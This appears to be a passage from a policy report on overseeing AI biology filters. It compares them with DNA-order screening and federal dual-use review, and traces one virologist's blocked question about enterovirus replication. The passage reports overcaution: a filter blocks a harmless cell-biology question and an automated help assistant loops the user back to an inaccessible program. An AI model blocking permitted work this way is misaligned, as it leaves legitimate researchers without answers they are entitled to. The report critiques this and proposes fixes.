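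A screening firm has to decide which ordered sequences deserve a closer look. Specialists call these "sequences of concern", and the term raises the same problems as the other definitions. A list of sequences from dangerous organisms is easy to apply, but it flags harmless material, since even a dangerous bacterium has many genes that only keep it alive. A list also can't include sequences nobody has seen before, and NTI notes that analysts doubt whether matching orders against watchlists will be enough as AI design tools improve.

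The proposed alternative is to screen sequences by function. This has the same drawback as replacing a list of agents with criteria, because somebody must decide which functions are worrying enough and how confident a prediction has to be. A toxin gene might be a sequence of concern in one order and part of an antivenom project in another. In such cases, screening firms have an advantage over filters because they have a named customer and a delivery address, and can hold an order for a few days while someone makes a phone call.

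### What carries over from human oversight

One habit AI companies could copy from two decades of committees is stating the standard they apply. HHS failed to do this for years, when it didn't explain what it meant by "reasonably anticipated". A company can't publish every rule, but it could tell users which subjects it deliberately restricts, what kind of harm it wants to prevent and roughly how much risk it accepts. A virologist whose question was blocked would then know whether to report an error or apply for access.

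Companies should also log the cases that people refer to them. The old federal review received so few referrals that nobody could tell whether the definition was narrow or the agencies were ignoring it. For a filter, this means counting contested blocks and recording the reviewer's decision and reason for each. Privacy limits how long a company can keep the conversations themselves. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for business customers that stores conversations on the customer's infrastructure. By default, Anthropic leaves any human review to the customer. This protects trade secrets, but it means that an employer would decide whether its own staff had misused the model.

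Sampling unflagged cases is harder for a filter than for the federal panel. In the earlier example of a million biology requests, the filter let through 989,906, including five hazardous ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the five. A company would do better to review mainly requests that scored just below the cutoff, plus a smaller random sample in case the scores are wrong. Random sampling works much better for blocked requests. Of the 10,094 in the example, 9,999 were harmless, so reading a few hundred of them at random would show what kinds of legitimate questions the filter was blocking.

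Having someone with no stake in the result make the decision is the hardest practice to copy. A funding agency wants its projects to succeed. An AI company earns money from each customer it approves but would be badly hurt if one of them caused an outbreak. It might therefore be too lenient with a large drug company and too strict with a lone researcher who pays for a personal account. An outside reviewer would have neither incentive. The government's partnership with Anthropic might provide some separation if officials help decide who qualifies, but national rivalry could then influence the decision as much as biology does.

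The federal panel has up to 90 days for a normal review, which is usually acceptable to a scientist waiting for a grant, but a scientist asking an AI model a question wants an answer in seconds. People therefore can't decide most disputed requests one at a time. They have to decide how to treat a whole class of requests, such as questions about how viruses behave inside cells, and let the filter apply that decision until someone presents a reason to change it.

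### Following one blocked question

In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the virologist in Taiwan gives the example of a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus multiplies in them. Enteroviruses are a common group of viruses, some of which cause the common cold. OpenAI's filter blocked the answer. The virologist guesses that it reacted to the words "virus" and "replication".

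Few specialists would consider this question dangerous. It asks for an explanation of cell biology, not help in the laboratory, so this error should be one of the easier ones to correct.

| Step | Who decides | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter screens the answer | OpenAI's automatic system | Existing | Blocked |
| The virologist seeks trusted access | OpenAI | Existing, for organizations only | Closed, because the university has no institutional account |
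| The virologist asks the help center | An automated assistant, according to the virologist | Existing | Directed back to trusted access |
| The virologist applies as an individual | OpenAI | Proposed by a forum user | Probably approved, with proof of employment and publications |
| A biologist reads the blocked answer | OpenAI, or a reviewer it pays | Proposed | Probably released within minutes |
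| The company corrects the rule or the training examples | OpenAI | Existing, but at the company's discretion | Similar questions get answers |
| An outside panel reviews the rule | Independent experts | Proposed | Needed only if the company defends the block |

The government's checks don't apply here. The virologist wasn't asking for American research money, so the federal panel has nothing to review. NIH's draft policy would not cover a question typed into a chatbot, and a DNA company would have no order to review.

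The final decision on the request currently comes at the third step. There, a help system that can't change the result sends the virologist back to a program that won't accept an application. The virologist writes that the policy "forces me to switch to other AI services", so whether the question gets an answer will probably depend on another company's filter.
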